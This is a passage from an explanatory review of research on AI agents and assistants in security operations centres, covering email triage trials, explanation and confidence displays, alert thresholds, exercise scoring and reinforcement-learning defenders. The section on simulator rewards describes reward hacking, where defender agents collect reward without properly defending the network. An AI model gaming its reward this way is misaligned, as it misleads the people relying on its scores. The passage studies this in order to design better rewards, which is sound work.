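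Finding the missed attacks does not take very long. Reading the 400 cleared emails without seeing the verdicts takes about 16 hours and turns up 17 attacks, or slightly less than an hour for each. The time per attack is longer where attacks are rarer, and passes two hours if only 10% of reported emails are malicious. It also depends heavily on how long each email takes. The control group needed about two and a half minutes for a harmless one, but Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* reports a Microsoft estimate of up to 30 minutes. At 30 minutes per email, each extra attack would take about 12 hours to find. False alarms add more work, since analysts without verdicts call about a third of the harmless emails malicious and somebody has to check those too.

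These figures probably overstate how well people catch attacks that an agent has missed. The trial's "missed" attacks were emails that the agent had recognised, and the control group found them no harder than the others. Attacks that an agent actually misses are likely to be more convincing, so people would miss them more often too. Analysts who knew that an agent had already cleared a pile might also read it less carefully than the control group did, even with the verdicts hidden.

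A better agent would strengthen the case for closing emails unseen. The Aware group confirmed 88% of the attacks the agent flagged. If that rate held, an agent with 90% recall would let the SOC catch about 79% of all attacks, the same as the control group, in a fraction of the time. With higher recall, the SOC would catch more attacks than it would by reading every email itself. Bono expected the agent to improve after the trial, and current language models are much stronger, so some products may well exceed 90% recall now.

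A SOC that closes every cleared email unread cannot tell whether its agent has missed attacks. It could check with little effort by giving analysts a random sample of cleared emails with the agent's verdicts hidden. Reading 40 of the 400 would take about an hour and a half and uncover one or two attacks. One sample would be too small to estimate the agent's recall reliably, but several months of samples would give a usable estimate.

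One missed report may not matter much if other employees report the same attack. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. A campaign like that would presumably produce many reports. Different analysts might judge those reports differently, which gives the SOC several chances to catch the attack, whereas an AI agent would be more likely to make the same mistake on every report.

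According to Microsoft's documentation, the same agent, renamed the Security Alert Triage Agent, now also handles alerts from cloud systems and user accounts. One such alert warns that an attacker has taken over an account after trying common passwords on many users. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Alert Triage Agent became generally available in November 2026, and that security teams must approve high-impact actions. Closing an alert may not seem high-impact, because it changes nothing on the network, but closing a real one leaves the attacker free to continue. Bono's trial covered only emails, so it doesn't estimate how often the agent closes real alerts of other kinds.

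### AI assistants in working SOCs

The organisers of a trial know which emails are attacks, but staff in a working SOC usually do not, so studies of real operations mostly measure things that are easier to count.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) linked the adoption of generative AI tools to fewer alerts per incident and a lower chance that a closed incident would be reopened. Staff also took less time to classify alerts about possible data leaks and to resolve conflicts between device policies. All four improvements were statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, but the study could not rule out other causes. For example, the organisations that adopted the tools may already have been better run.

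Reopened incidents are an awkward measure of quality. Fewer of them could mean that a SOC's analysts closed incidents correctly the first time, but it could also mean that they wrongly closed attacks and nobody noticed.

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied how analysts use a language model when they can ask it whatever they like. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4. About 31% were about commands found in logs, typically "what does this do?". Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want help understanding the evidence but prefer to decide for themselves.

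This may be partly because GPT-4 could not see the company's logs or search the Internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could not easily judge an alert. Its explanations also often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so even an analyst who asked only what a command did could receive something close to a verdict. The study did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were correct.

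By 2026, assistants could do much more of the investigation. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built one for the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts are students (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). It reads an alert, searches the logs, finds out whose device is involved and drafts the report an analyst would otherwise write. It has read-only access. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts of their own choosing, and three of them accounted for 100 of the 108. The analysts began to use it regularly only after it started attaching screenshots of its evidence.

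The analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. Most disagreements arose because the assistant's verdict was uncertain and the analyst's was not. For example, the assistant reached no clear verdict on 15 alerts for a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the Internet. The analysts closed them as harmless because they knew that students at the university often run such tools. These are the benign triggers from the previous section, and the assistant had no source of information about what was normal on this network.

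The three main users estimated that the assistant saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody timed comparable alerts without it. The estimate is plausible for two of them. One closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes, having earlier estimated 15 minutes without the assistant, and the other took a median of 9.9 minutes, having estimated 10 to 20. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, which was within the estimate for complex alerts but far above the eight minutes estimated for routine ones.

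Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and found that over-reliance on language models was a central concern. Banstola and colleagues think their own results partly address this. The analysts in their study read the assistant's drafts, changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught a web address that the assistant had invented.

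But the analysts' corrections were as lopsided as those in Bono's trial. They overruled the assistant on eight of the 30 alerts it labelled malicious and on none of the 38 it labelled benign. The assistant may have been right all 38 times, since most alerts at a university are harmless, or it may have cleared an attack that the analyst also missed. Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets, which would show whether any of the 38 was a real attack.

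## Do explanations, confidence scores and network pictures help analysts decide?

In the Microsoft trial, everyone who saw the agent's verdicts could also open its explanations, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Other experiments have varied what an interface adds to a verdict, such as the reasons for it, a confidence score or a picture of the network. They measure how often people decide correctly, how fast they are, how hard the work feels and how much they say they trust the software. The same addition often improves some of these measures and worsens others.

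### Four ways to explain an alert

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on a mock-up of a SIEM console. The first showed the AI's confidence as a bar. The second gave written reasons in two or three sentences. The third, a *counterfactual*, described what would have changed the AI's recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar and kept the written reasons one click away. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged four simulated alerts with every style.

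| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Stated trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

People were more accurate with counterfactuals than with written reasons, but they were slower and found the work much harder. They did at least as well with the hybrid, for less effort. Nobody worked without an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether any of the four explanation types is better than none.

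The score that Rajhans calls "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the automation. More trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it, and the paper does not report how often the AI was right. The paper also counted every change of mind after people read a hybrid explanation, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one, yet it describes these changes as justified.

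The differences in accuracy are less certain than they look. Participants made 96 decisions with each style, so the hybrid's lead over the confidence bar is about 17 correct answers. Scores out of four vary a lot by chance. With that much variation, these differences would give a test statistic of about 3, barely enough for significance. The paper reports 18.4, which would require participants to have scored almost identically.

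Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, yet Rajhans recommends them as the main explanation for trainees, with counterfactuals as a second step. Written reasons are quick to read, but a trainee who needs to learn to check an AI would probably do better to start with the counterfactuals.

### What explanations do when the AI is wrong

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining an AI's verdicts with giving no explanation. Their 57 participants knew something about AI but were not necessarily security professionals. Each judged the same 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones, and the AI's verdict was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the verdicts. Another had a dashboard with charts of what had influenced each verdict and what would have changed it. A third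 could question a chatbot that drew on the same information.

People who saw only the verdicts were right 62% of the time, compared with 74% for those with the dashboard and 71% for those with the chatbot. Accepting every verdict would have given 70%. The explanations seem to have improved accuracy mainly by making people agree with the verdicts more often. If each decision either accepted or rejected the verdict, the reported agreement rates imply that people with explanations accepted about 13 of the 14 correct verdicts, compared with 11 without them. On the same assumption, people accepted about four of the six wrong verdicts with the dashboard, the same as without explanations, and nearly five with the chatbot.

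Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often people who had started with the right answer kept it when the AI disagreed. The rate fell from 57% without explanations to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. This drop is steeper than expected from the other figures, perhaps because each person had only a few such cases. Despite the lower rate with the chatbot, participants found it slightly more useful than the dashboard and trusted the two about equally.

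A larger experiment outside security found a similar pattern. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one, and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle. With the scores, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations instead of 86%, decided about a second faster, found the work easier and trusted the software more. But they were hardly better at catching its mistakes, rejecting 73% of the wrong recommendations with the scores and 72% without. The display did contain evidence of these mistakes. For instance, when the software had not accounted for bad weather on a route, the weather symbol was missing from its chart.

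An accurate explanation can mislead an analyst. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a tool that explains alerts from an intrusion detector. The detector raised a false alarm about harmless but rare events, such as a maintenance process doing something atypical. The tool correctly displayed the unusual connections behind the alert, which made the false alarm look justified. An analyst who knew about the maintenance could have dismissed the alarm, but the explanation could not include that information because the model did not have it.

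Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this when people saw an AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, people were about equally confident with and without explanations.

### Suggesting what to look up

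Software can also help analysts before they reach a verdict by suggesting which evidence to read. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations what information, such as packet counts or traffic contents, analysts looked up for different alerts. It then suggests what to look up for a new alert. Records of real investigations were scarce, so the researchers trained it on simulated analysts.

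They tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants classified four alerts with all the data on screen and four with only the data it selected. In both cases they saw charts of the evidence for and against each type of attack, but no recommended answer. With the selected data, accuracy rose from 65% to 87%, above the 75% that the software achieved on its own, and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Workload fell slightly, and stated trust was, if anything, slightly lower.

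The gain is 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from one kind of alert, a harmless event that the AI tended to mistake for an attack. No participant classified these alerts correctly when all the data was on screen. Each participant saw only one such alert with each display, so a different choice of alerts could have produced a much smaller gain.

In a final round, participants could add to or change ContextBuddy's selection. Accuracy fell back to 65% and the time rose to 183 seconds. Everyone did this round last and with the same four alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts may explain the worse results. But this version is also the closest to a real SOC, where an analyst can always open another log. The benefit for novices may have come from hiding most of the data, which would be dangerous if the hidden part held the only trace of an attack. Singh and colleagues suggest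 that choosing one's own data may take more expertise, and plan to test professionals.

### When "90% likely harmless" is not enough

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software turns out to be right. Of all the alerts labelled "90% likely harmless", nine in ten should be harmless. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 1% of events are attacks, a program that labels every event "1% likely to be an attack" is calibrated but doesn't help analysts tell which events are attacks.

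Even a good score does not settle what to do, because that depends on the cost of each mistake. Write *p* for the probability that an alert is a real attack, *C* for the cost of a needless escalation and *H* for the harm of a missed attack. Escalating costs *C* if the alert is harmless, which averages out at *C*(1 − *p*). Closing the alert costs *H* if it is an attack, which averages out at *Hp*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

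*Hp* > *C*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a needless escalation, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of being an attack. An alert labelled "90% likely harmless" has a 10% chance. Closing it does an average harm of 2*C*, where *C* is the harm from one needless escalation, while escalating it does an average harm of 0.9*C*. The analyst should therefore escalate it, even though someone reading the label might be inclined to close it.

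The threshold hardly changes if escalating a real attack also has a cost, such as a senior analyst's time. Escalation then costs *C* whether or not the alert is a real attack, and the threshold becomes *C*/*H*, or exactly 5%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that can hand decisions to people, uses this version and proves that exactly one threshold minimises the expected cost when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration does most harm near the threshold. If a program reports 3% for alerts that are attacks 8% of the time, an analyst who follows the rule will close alerts that should be escalated.

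Under the Microsoft trial's scoring, the threshold was 20%, well above the 5% of cleared emails that were attacks. At a ratio of 20 to one, the threshold would have been almost exactly 5%.

A SOC rarely knows *C* and *H* precisely, and *C* depends on how busy the SOC is. When the queue is full, each needless escalation delays other work, so the threshold should rise.

### Do people make better decisions with a score?

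*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) describes a display designed around this rule. It shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert. The paper assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for escalating at about 9%. On a public dataset of network traffic, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77 with one of the two detectors tested, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

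The researchers tested the display with simulated analysts that followed fixed rules, not with people. The baseline analyst escalated at 50% or above, the one with a misleading display at 70%, and the one with the new display at 9%. Misses fell with the new display because the researchers had lowered the threshold. They plan a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test whether people would follow the recommendations.

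The uncertainty label also seems to be applied to the wrong alerts. It marks alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and recommends escalating them even if they fall below the threshold, but with a threshold of 9%, they are always above it. The close calls are the alerts near 9%, which the display labels as having low uncertainty.

Real analysts might also lose patience with such a low threshold. Of the escalations recommended just above 9%, about ten in eleven are false alarms. Sonar software for detecting underwater mines has the same problem. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain that designers make it flag objects readily to avoid missing a mine, but that many false alarms may make operators trust and rely on it less.

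The experiment with uncrewed vehicles tested confidence labels on people. About half the students saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. The labels were accurate. On average, Tatasciore and colleagues found no benefit in accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students used the labels, rejecting 74% of wrong recommendations when the software was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of the correct recommendations when the software was somewhat confident, so they were no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

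The cost rule helps to explain this. With only two vehicles to choose from and both mistakes equally bad, a recommendation that is 60% likely to be right is still better than the alternative, so a low-confidence label was a reason to check the advice but not to reject it. The students spent longer on these recommendations, but the extra time did not help them find the errors. With a security alert, one mistake is so much worse than the other that a rise in probability from 2% to 10% should change the decision. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from confidence scores in a SOC, especially if the display also shows the threshold.

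Doctors react to low AI confidence scores in much the same way. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low scores made participants trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer. High scores slightly reduced their accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement can also drift towards the AI's displayed confidence, although feedback on their answers weakened the effect. When a SOC asks analysts how sure they are, their answers may therefore partly reflect the AI's score.

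The wording of a recommendation can also signal confidence. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) report that people sorting simulated alerts accepted recommendations more readily when the AI phrased them assertively. People also moved towards automatic acceptance faster when they saw several high-confidence recommendations in a row. These findings are plausible, but the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and some participants were not security professionals.

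### A network map in three dimensions

A picture of the network is meant to improve *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding how it fits together and predicting what comes next. In *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity*, Ask, Kullman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a three-dimensional picture does this better than a flat one. Twenty-two cadets at the Norwegian military's cyber academy worked in pairs on data from a blue team's network at Locked Shields 2022.

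Six pairs wore headsets that showed the network in the room around them, with machines as cubes and connections as lines. The cadets could walk among the cubes and pick one up to see its connections. The other five pairs had a paper diagram and Arkime, a program that draws the same network on a flat screen. One cadet in each pair first learned the layout and explained it to the other. The pair then searched for the five red-team machines sending the most traffic to the blue team.

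| Average per cadet, unless stated | 3D headset | Flat screen and paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cadets who picked the correct flat map of the network | 4 of 12 | 9 of 10 |
| Red-team machines correctly identified, out of 5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Attacked parts of the network identified, out of 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Confidence in the list of red-team machines | 54% | 27% |
| Felt demand of communicating (11-point scale) | 7.3 | 8.0 |

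The headset group did much better at finding the attackers and finished the search sooner. The flat-screen group was better at recognising the map, but the test used flat maps like the one that group had studied. The headset group was also less confident in its map answers, so the impressive picture did not make them overconfident.

Communication improved in some respects. Observers heard the headset pairs check each other's understanding more often, talk less about whether they had finished, and interrupt or ignore each other less. They rated communicating as slightly less demanding, but other kinds of teamwork load, such as coordination, did not differ significantly. Each display had a different observer, so some of the difference could come from how the two observers counted, although they agreed closely on the one pair they both scored.

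Ask and colleagues analysed 22 individuals, but partners searched together and could consult their notes when they answered, so most of these results effectively come from only 11 independent cases. The gap in red-team machines found is probably too large to be chance. The result on describing the attackers' activity is much less certain because it only just reached significance.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the third dimension, because the two displays presented traffic differently. On the headsets, brighter lines meant more traffic, so the busiest attackers stood out. On the flat screen, lines varied in thickness, and cadets had to hover over each one to read the amount. A list sorted by traffic would presumably have answered the question faster than either picture. Still, *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), a survey of such displays, found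 that most studies comparing 3D screens with flat ones reported benefits, so depth may well help with some tasks.

The cadets' decisions did not differ between the displays. Given four possible responses, 20 of the 22 chose to start incident response on selected machines, and the other two were both in the headset group. The cadets had similar training and may have picked the safe option on an unfamiliar network. Because nearly all of them chose the same response, the result cannot show whether a better picture leads to better decisions.

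## What do cyber ranges measure in people and in machines?

The Norwegian cadets picked a response from a list, and nobody carried it out. In a full exercise, the defenders' decisions change the network, and the organisers score the consequences. Researchers who train AI defenders in simulators also use scores, but they use them to train the defenders as well as to rank them.

### How a blue team gains and loses points

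Vykopal and colleagues published the final scores from the 2017 exercise in Brno. The services column shows the points remaining from the initial 100,000 after deductions for outages, and the help column shows the penalties for asking the organisers for help.

| Team | Services | Attacks | Reports and media | Users' requests | Help | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 91,843 | −8,500 | 9,000 | −1,100 | 0 | 91,243 |
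| 5 | 92,230 | −5,000 | 3,600 | −400 | 0 | 90,430 |
| 2 | 81,280 | −10,750 | 6,425 | −4,000 | 0 | 72,955 |
| 4 | 74,518 | −11,000 | 6,650 | 0 | −4,000 | 66,168 |
| 3 | 85,756 | −12,000 | 2,475 | −1,700 | −9,500 | 65,031 |

The five teams lost about 74,000 points to outages and about 47,000 to successful attacks. Team 5 did best on both but came second, because Team 1 earned 5,400 more points for its reports and answers to journalists. Team 3 came last, but would have been third if it had not lost 9,500 points for getting help.

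The scoring has no separate category for detection. A team that spots an intruder but fails to stop the attack gets the same red-team penalty as a team that notices nothing, although it may have more to include in its reports. Restoration affects the score mainly through the length of the outage.

Locked Shields had a similar gap in 2017. Maennel (2017), in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, points out that teams lost the same number of points for a successful attack no matter how long they had held out. In earlier years, the organisers had also kept the scoring rules from the teams so that the teams would concentrate on good work rather than points.

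### Measuring what people learn

A high score may only mean that a team was already skilled before the exercise. In Brno, the two lowest-scoring teams rated the exercise most useful, at 4.5 and 5 out of 5, while the winners gave it 3.5. Each rating is an average over at most four people, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure learning separately from scores.

Maennel proposed recording five timestamps for each attack: when the red team starts, when it gets in, when the blue team notices, when the blue team starts responding, and when the service works again. These timestamps are more informative than the score.

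| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack starts | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Attacker gets in | 10:10 | 10:10 |
| Team notices | 10:50 | 10:15 |
| Team starts work on it | 10:55 | 10:50 |
| Service restored | 11:10 | 11:10 |

Both teams took an hour from break-in to recovery, so they would lose about the same number of points. But Team A took 40 minutes to notice the attack and should practise monitoring. Team B noticed within five minutes but took 35 more to get somebody working on it, which points to a problem with leadership and priorities. The ten minutes before the break-in depend on how well each team had hardened its machines.

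Maennel treats learning as a change in these intervals when a similar attack recurs. If a team reacts faster to the same attack on a different machine, it has probably learned something that carries over.

The method is meant to avoid interrupting anyone. The red team's log supplies the first two times and the scoring system the last. Maennel suggests inferring the other two from network traffic, because a burst of data between a defender's computer and the attacked machine means somebody is working on it. That seems reasonable for the start of the repair, but less so for detection, since an analyst can notice an alert on the SIEM without connecting to the machine. Maennel planned to check a sample by asking the teams, and left analysing a complete exercise for later work.

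Shorter intervals are not always better. Maennel cites measurements from a 2015 US exercise in which teams that spent 20 minutes or more classifying an incident did so more accurately.

The researchers in Brno tried something simpler, a timeline of each team's score that the team could open half an hour after the exercise ended. It had a coloured dot for every penalty or award that a person had entered, and trainees could click on a dot to record, for example, whether they had recognised the attack. The 18 trainees whose activity the software logged spent between one and eight and a half minutes on the timeline, and seven of them recorded such answers. Thirteen trainees rated its usefulness at 3.5 out of 5 on average. Three teams asked for more detail, because the timeline showed what had happened but not how. Another comment was that some attacks appeared much later than they had happened,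 because the red team entered its penalties by hand. Such late entries would also make Maennel's intervals inaccurate.

A questionnaire from Singapore measures trainees' experience more systematically. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses language models to write attack scenarios for exercises. Their questionnaire for comparing these scenarios with human-written ones has 12 items, rated on a seven-point scale, on how much trainees feel they learned, how engaged they were, how believable the scenario was and how challenging it was.

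They used it at CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise in defending critical infrastructure. Six blue teams each faced two scenarios written by people and one written by AEGIS, without knowing which was which. Of the 129 participants, 75 gave usable answers. The average ratings for the two kinds of scenario differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations on each of the four dimensions, and the researchers concluded that AEGIS scenarios can replace human-written ones.

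But the scenarios were very different. Attackers in the human scenarios took over 11 and 28 machines and used more varied techniques, while those in the AEGIS scenarios took over only three and four. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. Alternatively, the questionnaire may be unable to detect differences in what people learned. A statistical check confirmed that the answers group into the four intended dimensions, but nobody tested whether participants who felt they had learned a lot could do anything new afterwards.

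### Rewards in a simulator

Many AI defenders learn by *reinforcement learning*. The program plays a simulated attack thousands of times and adjusts its choices to increase a number called the reward. CybORG is a widely used simulator for this, and a series of competitions called the CAGE challenges runs on it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write out the reward from the second challenge. At each step it is

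−0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *R* − 10*I*,

where *h* is the number of ordinary computers under the attacker's control and *s* the number of servers. *R* is 1 if the defender restores a machine to its original state in that step, and *I* is 1 if the attacker carries out a disruptive action. Otherwise they are 0. The best possible total is zero.

The reward formula deducts one point for restoring a machine and 0.1 points for each step that an office computer stays under the attacker's control. Restoring an office computer therefore improves the score only if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps or used it to reach something more valuable. An agent trained on this reward will tend to follow this weighting, whether or not the owner of a real network would agree with it.

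An agent gets no direct reward for protecting anything the reward formula omits. To demonstrate this, Mujtaba and colleagues trained an agent with database, web and login servers left out of its reward. They could then make it protect those servers without retraining, by mixing its preferences with a second set that favoured them, but this could lower its reward.

An agent can also collect reward without defending the network properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends rewarding only a few outcomes that clearly matter, so that there is less to exploit. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. To get a score that did not depend on any of the rewards they were comparing, they counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step. Compromised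 machines are normally counted only at the end, which leaves out any machine that the attacker takes and the defender cleans within the same step.

Agents were trained 25 times with each type of reward. In Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator than CybORG, the best reward gave one point when no machine was compromised, took one away when all were, and was otherwise zero. Agents trained on it lost fewer machines than agents penalised for each compromised machine and for taking certain actions. Agents penalised only when every machine was compromised did worst, perhaps because they had no reason to prefer losing one machine to losing most of them.

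### What a leaderboard position means

The fourth CAGE challenge ranks defenders by their average reward. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined KEEP and H-MARL, the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. In their runs, KEEP lost about 187 points per simulated attack and H-MARL about 136. H-MARL scored higher mostly because it restored fewer machines. Each restore command carries a one-point penalty, which the challenge's published reward tables do not list, and this penalty accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders.

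The penalty could also hide good decisions. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule that chose the right machine to restore 65% of the time by KEEP's own criterion, compared with 46% for KEEP. The rule also recovered more than KEEP did but finished 333 points behind. A restore takes five steps, and the simulator silently ignores any command sent to a busy agent but still deducts points for it. When the rule waited for agents to be free, they could no longer detect a difference between its score and KEEP's.

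Chance also affects scores. KEEP chooses partly at random, and two sets of 100 attacks with the same defender differed by up to 15 points, yet less than five points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. The problem is worse in human exercises. Each team plays only once, so nobody knows whether Team 1, which beat Team 5 by 813 points in Brno, would win again.

### How weights decide the ranking

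Suppose an AI agent isolates every machine that looks suspicious. It blocks all the attacks, but services are available only 60% of the time. A human team blocks 70% of the attacks and keeps services available 95% of the time. The organisers score each with a weighted average of the share of attacks blocked and service availability.

| Weight on availability and on blocking | Agent | Human team |
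|---|---:|---:|
| 50% and 50% | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The humans win with the first set of weights and the agent wins with the second, although neither side's defence has changed. The lead switches when availability has a weight of about 46%. An organiser could justify either set, since a hospital would presumably put more weight on availability than an archive of state secrets would.

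A weighted average also lets perfect blocking make up for a network that hardly anyone can use. If an organisation cannot work with services down 40% of the time, an agent that leaves them down that long has failed, whatever the weights. Organisers could set a minimum for each goal and publish the separate figures alongside the total.

### The Rutgers game

A direct comparison of people and machines needs a task that both can do. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, used a small game at Rutgers University. A network has six nodes, each holding a different amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chooses one node to protect, and the attacker, a program that learns from its results, chooses one to attack. If the attacker picks an unprotected node, it gets that node's data. Its choices are mostly random at the start and mostly deliberate by the end.

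Eighty people who worked in software and IT services played against this attacker. Forty saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other forty also saw forecasts of where the attacker was likely to go next. Two automated defenders played the same game. One learned only from results, and the other also used a model of the attacker.

Both groups of people were ahead of both programs in the first ten rounds, the programs led in the next ten, and the people were ahead again in the last twenty. In the final ten rounds, the group with forecasts came first, followed by the other people, the program with a model of the attacker, and the simpler program. The gaps were small, and the programs were also learning from scratch. Forty rounds was very little practice for them, so the game does not show how people compare with a fully trained agent.

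The score is the share of all data that stays safe, and it cannot fall very low because the attacker takes at most one node per round. If the six nodes held equal amounts of data, a defender who guessed wrong every time would still score 0.833, and one who guessed at random would average 0.861. The real nodes held unequal amounts, so the exact minimum was different, but good and bad defenders still get similar scores.

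People with forecasts averaged 0.859 and people without them 0.853, a difference that could easily be chance. If the nodes are equal, the gap of 0.006 means one or two more blocked attacks in 40 rounds. The confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.006 to 0.019, or from about one fewer blocked attack to nearly five more on the same assumption, so a useful benefit is still possible.

The researchers posted the two games as separate jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on the same morning. People played whichever one they accepted, so they were not assigned at random. If the two listings attracted different kinds of people, this could have created or hidden a difference between the groups.

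The forecast group also finished sooner, with a median of 255 seconds compared with 342. They may have used the forecasts to think more efficiently, or just followed them. Aref and colleagues suggest that occasional wrong forecasts would distinguish the two, since people who just follow the forecasts would do worse when these were wrong.

People and programs differed more clearly in how they responded to the previous result. People chose the same node again 27% to 36% of the time after a successful defence, but only 8% to 13% of the time after a failure. The programs showed no such pattern. An attacker who noticed this habit could return to a node straight after taking it, but the habit can't be seen in the average score.

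### Agents on a real range

Simulators leave out much of what happens on a working network. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders in a simulator and then moved them to CRATE, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The range's network had 37 virtual machines, and simulated employees exchanged email and opened files on it. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. Every 30 seconds, a defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic with other parts of the network, or wait.

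The researchers ran 134 of these attacks. At each step, a defender received penalty points for each machine the attacker controlled, based on how confidential its data was and how important it was to keep that data unaltered. The defender also received points for each machine it had shut down, based on how much people needed it, and half as many for a machine it had only disconnected. One attacker explored widely, and the other went almost directly for the payroll server. Five people with experience of reading logs did the same task with the same two actions, two against the exploring attacker and three against the direct one. The table gives the average penalties with simulated employees present, where lower is better.

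| Defender | Exploring attacker: damage + disruption | Total | Direct attacker: damage + disruption | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Agent trained without them | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 |
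| No defence | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 |

Against the exploring attacker, the people's total was a third of the best agent's. They limited the damage as well as the most aggressive agent did and caused less than a tenth of the disruption. Only two people faced this attacker, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is very large.

The agents' main weakness was handling false alerts. Adding simulated employees raised the agents' and the rule's costs against the direct attacker by 80% to 109%, largely because these defenders shut down machines after harmless activity. The better agent had trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, while the range with employees had a false-alert rate of about 3.3%.

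Against the direct attacker, doing nothing incurred a lower total penalty than any agent, and about the same penalty as the human defence. This follows from the scoring weights, because disruption carried a heavy penalty in the scenario and this attacker took few valuable machines. According to the figures in the table, attack damage would have to count about 10% more for the people to beat doing nothing, and about 3.4 times as much for the best agent to do so. Nyberg and colleagues say the agents would need an increase of roughly 30%, but that fits only the runs without simulated employees.

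An ordinary change in traffic can make a trained system perform much worse. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained an attack detector on an emulated company network, where it missed almost none of the attacker's movements between machines. Its performance collapsed on a version of the network where browsers repeatedly tried and failed to look up an Internet address. These harmless requests made up about 90% of the traffic.

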